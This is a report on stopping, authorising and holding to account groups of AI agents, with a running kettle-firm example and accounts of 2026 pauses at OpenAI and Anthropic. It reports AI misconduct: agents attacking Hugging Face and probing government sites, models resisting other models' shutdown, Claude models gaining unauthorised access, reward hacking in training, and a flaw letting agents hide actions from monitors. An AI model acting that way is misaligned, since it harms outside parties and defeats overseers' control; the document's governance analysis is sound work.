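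The choice depends on how much harm the agents might do in that time. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 agents are in the middle of a job, and each abandoned job costs €20 to clean up. An immediate stop costs €10,000. If all 5,000 get five more minutes, which we'll assume is enough to finish the jobs, they take 25,000 actions. Waiting is worthwhile only if the average action does less than €0.40 of harm. If only the 500 busy agents continue, they take 2,500 actions, and the limit rises to €4.

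A staged stop works only if the agents keep to their narrower permissions or software enforces them. In some tests, models resisted the shutdown of other models, so an operator shouldn't rely on agents to carry out the stop. If the operator can't restrict what the agents do, an immediate stop is safer.

A pause is useful when the operator isn't sure that anything is wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause customers' tasks. In ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, it may then prompt the user to review the action before the task continues. When another company's software is using the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

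### When only some of the agents stop

A partial stop can leave agents acting on different versions of the group's decision. Suppose the kettle firm stops its buying agent at 15:00 on Wednesday, ten minutes before entry 57 returns the group to Supplier A. If the firm later restores the agent from a checkpoint, the agent's context will still contain entry 41. It may then order from Supplier B while the payments agent refuses to pay.

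The agents still running may also misinterpret the stopped agents' silence. They might take it as agreement during an objection window, or conclude that an agent has failed and take over its work, as one OpenAI agent did in July with a teammate's file. At the kettle firm, the stock agent might start ordering from Supplier B because the buying agent no longer answers. A stop can also leave too few agents for a quorum. If ten agents need seven votes and the operator stops four, the other six can't adopt anything. They can't even revoke the decision that led to the stop, so the operator would have to revoke that decision directly.

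Long-lived tokens can accidentally leave a fleet only partly stopped. If tokens last 60 minutes and their expiry times are evenly spread, half the fleet still has access 30 minutes after the operator blocks renewal.

One remedy is to number each restart of the fleet. Every agent receives the current number when it starts, and the firm's payment software rejects requests that carry an older one. After a stop, the operator raises the number, so an agent that is still running can't pay anyone, whatever its context contains. Restored agents should get the new number only after they have loaded the current log.

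### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted large parts of their work in 2026 and restarted it piece by piece. Their accounts mostly concern models in training and testing, but they give some idea of how a large operator stops and resumes work.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. The company then used those failures to build new tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a much larger pause. It stopped using its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work separately before allowing it to resume.

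OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued after that, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

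After its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic paused outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The tests resumed with stronger monitoring and isolation. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until the monitoring software was improved.

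In February, Anthropic had noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from a checkpoint saved before the model learned this behaviour. A pause alone would have left the behaviour in the model. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them.

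After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found unknown software flaws, reached the live internet and discovered ways to communicate between environments that were meant to be separate. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The 11 days are counted from the incident, so the wider pause, which began later, was shorter.

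OpenAI restarted training in offline environments that it had built for this purpose and describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It said it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. While such a flaw remains, agents can act without triggering any stop that depends on the monitor.

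## Who may decide, who may reverse and who is answerable

The kettle firm can stop its own agents, but it cannot stop Supplier B's sales agent, even if that agent took part in the same decision. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who has authority over the agents: one organisation governs them all, several organisations follow common rules, or the agents have no common authority.

### How powers shrink as more organisations join

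| Power | One organisation | Several organisations with shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a decision | The operator, or agents it has authorised | Each firm for its own part, within the rules | Each firm for its own agents |
| Revoke it | The operator | Each firm can withdraw its agents' authority, but ending a binding deal takes consent or a dispute process | Each firm can stop acting on it but can't make others stop |
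| Stop the agents | The operator | Each firm stops its own, and a marketplace can suspend any participant | Each firm stops its own |
| Repair the effects | The operator, within its own systems | The firms together, under their agreement | Whoever is willing to help, or a court if the injured party can find someone to sue |

An organisation that governs every agent has all four powers within its own systems, but it may not know that it needs to use them. OpenAI governed the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 but didn't connect them with the attack until days later.

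A firm can also overestimate its control. If it builds a customer-service system for people and a customer sends an agent instead, the firm is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern. A firm's own agents can also take it into a more open setting without its consent, as OpenAI's did in July. Reid and colleagues write that a firm enters such a setting by choosing to deploy agents there, but they also describe how security researchers at Zenity Labs tricked an agent into setting up a new chat channel, through which an outside bot could send the agent messages.

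Shared rules can work well between organisations. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. Firms whose agents trade with each other can write such rules together or accept those of a marketplace.

However, they lose the power to undo a deal alone. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent is allowed to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

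The company could have prevented this by having the agent recheck its authority just before it committed. The marketplace could also require both agents to restate the terms before committing, and then allow a cooling-off period during which a person can cancel. Neither company can inspect the other's agents, so they can test the whole system properly only through joint trials.

On the open internet, there may be no marketplace to appeal to. Nobody can give every agent an identity or tell how many independent parties a group of agents represents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per person. A vote among these agents would mostly reflect who had registered the most.

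A firm can restrict its own agents to trusted services, limit their tools and spending, or withdraw them. But if an attacker tampers with a tool that thousands of agents use, each operator can disconnect only its own agents. No standards body has brought operators together to arrange a joint halt, and Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.

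### Which decisions agents can make alone

Agents can vote on what to do, but a vote doesn't give them permission to do it. Suppose the kettle firm's buying agent can commit up to €10,000 and its payments agent can pay up to €100,000. If the buying agent asks for a €21,600 deposit and the payments agent pays it, assuming that someone has approved it, the group has exceeded the buying agent's limit, even if five agents voted for the deposit. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the original authority at every sensitive action.

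They also suggest letting software handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and sending a person those that are irreversible, unfamiliar, uncertain or likely to have a large effect outside the firm. The kettle firm could divide the powers like this:

| Decision | Who can adopt it | Who can call a review | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder up to €5,000 from the current supplier | The buying agent | Any agent or employee | The buying agent or purchasing manager |
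| Change a price by up to 5% | The agents, by vote | Any agent or employee | The agents, by vote, or the sales manager |
| Change supplier or pay a deposit | The purchasing manager, on the agents' proposal | Any agent, employee or affected supplier | The purchasing manager |
| Raise the agents' spending limits | The finance director | Any employee | The finance director |

Many people and agents can call a review in this scheme because a short pause usually does little harm. Fewer can approve a large commitment, and whoever proposes one can't also approve it. Requests for review should reach someone outside the group. In July, OpenAI's agents raised their doubts only on their own message board.

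The person or program that reviews a request also needs more options than yes and no. Tallam lists six: pause the action, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the request, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back the action. The purchasing manager could have deferred the order from Supplier B until the certificate arrived. Tallam also argues that software should check an agent's whole plan, because a series of permitted actions can produce a result that nobody authorised. The kettle firm might let each agent do its part of a supplier change but still want a person to approve the whole change.

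### Whether people can keep up

One objection to human approval is that agents make too many decisions for people to review. If a fleet makes 5,000 decisions an hour and a person needs two minutes to review each one, the operator needs 167 reviewers. With ten reviewers, each decision gets about seven seconds, which is too short to read all of Supplier B's offer. Reid and colleagues warn that people in this position begin to trust whatever the system proposes, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to judge them.

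This is a convincing argument against having people approve every action, but not against having them approve a few. If only 1% of the 5,000 decisions need approval, two reviewers can handle them. Anthropic's internal monitor gives an idea of how much software can filter. It blocked only about 29 actions an hour in August, which one person could examine at two minutes each. However, this figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

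Reviewing group decisions also takes less time than reviewing the actions that follow from them. The kettle firm's change of supplier led to seven actions. The purchasing manager could have approved the change once, with a maximum price and a list of permitted payments, and left software to check each action against those limits.

Reviewers can still fall behind. If 50 requests arrive each hour and one reviewer can handle 30, 160 are waiting after eight hours, more than five hours' work. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. The agents lose some of their speed, but otherwise reviewers have to work faster and check less.

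An operator can test its reviewers by planting bad requests among the real ones. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 when they have plenty of time but only 8 of 20 on a normal day, their workload is probably the problem. If they miss most of the bad requests even with plenty of time, they may be getting the wrong information. For example, a manager who sees only "€18, six days" will approve Supplier B however carefully they read it.

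### Identifying agents and recording what they did

A record can link a group's decision to its members only if each agent has its own identity. Reid and colleagues recommend an identifier for every running instance, linked to a named person who is answerable for it. If all five of the kettle firm's agents used one shared account, the bank's records would show that the firm had paid a deposit but not which agent had sent it. For the decision to change supplier, the firm would need to record:

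- which instance proposed it, and which ones supported or opposed it;
- what information each had read;
- which permission each relied on, and who granted it;
- who approved the decision, and who can revoke it;
- every action that followed, including those of helper agents.

When several firms are involved, each holds only its own part of the record. They can join these parts if they use common identities and a log that reveals any later changes. Each firm also signs the entries about its own agents. The signature prevents the firm from later denying that it vouched for an entry, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

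Chan (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argues that agents will need shared systems to link actions to agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Chan argues that agents will need these systems as much as the internet needs HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes up this proposal and finds the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm less mature. If so, it may be easier to learn which agents joined a decision than to reverse its effects.

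Some agents will have no recognised identity. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace them without registering every agent in advance. Investigators place distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for that text. Exact phrases worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection. To trace owners who filter or reword what their agents read, the researchers put the signal in the meaning of the text, so that removing it also makes the agent worse at its task. The method depends on the provider's cooperation and records, so it would help little with an agent that someone runs entirely on their own computers.

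### Safer agents or safer interactions

One view is that developers should concentrate on making each agent safe. They can test an agent before release, and a safe agent will still behave well in any group, whoever runs the others. No new institution is needed. The July attack supports this view, since a few agents refused to take part, and there would have been no attack if every agent had refused.

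The opposing view is that individually safe agents can still form a dangerous group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven conditions that contribute to these failures, such as unequal information, network effects and competition that favours certain kinds of agent. One of its case studies is algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market. Reid and colleagues likewise conclude that governance has to target the system of interacting agents.

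The disagreement partly depends on whether a harmful outcome requires any agent to do something it could recognise as wrong. In the July attack, many agents knew they were breaking into another company's systems, so better individual behaviour would have helped. But when two agents overwrite each other's changes to a stock record, neither has done anything it could recognise as wrong, and the remedy is a rule about writing to the record. An operator needs both better individual behaviour and rules for interaction. It can work on its own agents' behaviour immediately, but rules for interaction between firms require the other firms to agree.

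### One authority or many

People also disagree about who should make the rules when agents meet on the open internet. A central authority could issue identities, cancel them everywhere and order a halt, much as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Agents act so quickly that they could do damage before several authorities agreed on a halt. But a mistaken order from a central authority would interrupt everyone, an attacker who took over the authority could control every agent's access, and no existing body has power over all the operators.

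Alternatively, many independent authorities can operate side by side, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. Participants voluntarily adopt common standards and use services that support them. This can start without a treaty, and the failure of one service needn't disable the rest. Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, became nearly universal this way. The technical standards for agents' identities are mature, but there is no widely trusted issuer yet.

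The main weakness of a voluntary system is that the most dangerous agents may stay outside it. Identities are also hard to withdraw, because issuers cannot reliably notify everyone who might check them. Issuers can instead make credentials expire quickly, but this works poorly for long-running agents.

Different powers may need different arrangements. Several organisations can issue identities, since each firm can choose which issuers to trust. A halt only partly works if a large operator ignores it, so operators would have to agree in advance who can order one, even if they leave everything else to separate authorities.

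### What official rules require

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or lenders assess borrowers. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override or reverse their output, and interrupt them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must monitor them, keep their logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

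These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Both articles deal with an AI system that has a provider and a user. A firm could oversee all its agents as one system, but neither article sets out a procedure for revoking a decision that several firms' agents made together. The kettle firm's purchasing agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

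Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit what agents can do, decide where a person must give approval, use technical controls and prepare the people who will work with the agents. Reid and colleagues list it as guidance for single agents, but they also cite it when advising firms to map the data that passes between them. The framework offers an operator useful advice about its own agents but gives nobody authority over a group of agents that spans several firms.

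In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop voluntary standards. The initiative covers security, identity and the ability of different developers' agents to work together, but it doesn't settle who can approve or reverse decisions that agents make as a group.

### Responsibility when nobody made the decision

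Even complete records may not identify anyone who caused the harm. Reid and colleagues imagine a market where many people use shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch to it. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which does the same. Each agent gets its user a good price, and nobody decides to destabilise the market. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say that only the participating agents as a group can be held to have caused the result.

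That doesn't tell an injured customer whom to ask for compensation. Dismissal and liability don't deter an AI agent as they would a person, so responsibility has to fall on people and organisations. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning it in advance to particular roles, such as the system's owner, the person who approves its decisions or the person in charge of a safeguard. Someone is then answerable without anyone first having to find one decisive mistake.

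Dividing losses equally can discourage prevention, even though it may seem fair. Suppose Supplier B's uncertified kettles will lead to a €60,000 recall unless the marketplace runs a €30,000 check. If the marketplace, Supplier B and the kettle firm would each pay a third of the recall, the check would save the marketplace only €20,000, so it has no financial reason to run it. It would have one if it had to pay for the whole recall. If Supplier B could avoid the recall by getting a €5,000 certificate, it would make more sense for Supplier B to pay for the recall instead.

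Firms can write this kind of rule into the agreement that governs their agents. The agreement wouldn't normally bind a customer who never signed it, and on the open internet there may be no agreement at all. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and lawmakers to decide how existing law applies and whether an agent without an owner could become a legal person. Injured people could then sue the agent, but they would recover money only if it had assets.

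### What outside investigators could see and publish

Someone has to establish the facts before anyone can assign responsibility. After the July attack, OpenAI held most of the evidence about its agents, and outside investigators depended on what it agreed to share.

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test they were taking. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they couldn't run the main model involved or search the company's systems themselves. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

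OpenAI could redact the investigators' account, but they could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. They reported no important removals beyond those marked in the text. One of the marked removals concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

METR had asked for more access. It wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These researchers would be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of that data to find out how it had influenced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Without this access, Wijk and colleagues could describe how the agents came to join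 the attack but not how training had made them willing to do so.

A separate pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August, gave outsiders deeper access but less freedom to publish. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Both worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. This time, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

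In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four groups that study AI safety. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

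Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the terms it describes limit the assessors' independence. AI companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. That can justify keeping some information out of a public report, but it is a weaker reason for letting the company choose which employees an assessor interviews. Assessors could protect trade secrets and still tell the public when a company had withheld something that mattered to their conclusions.
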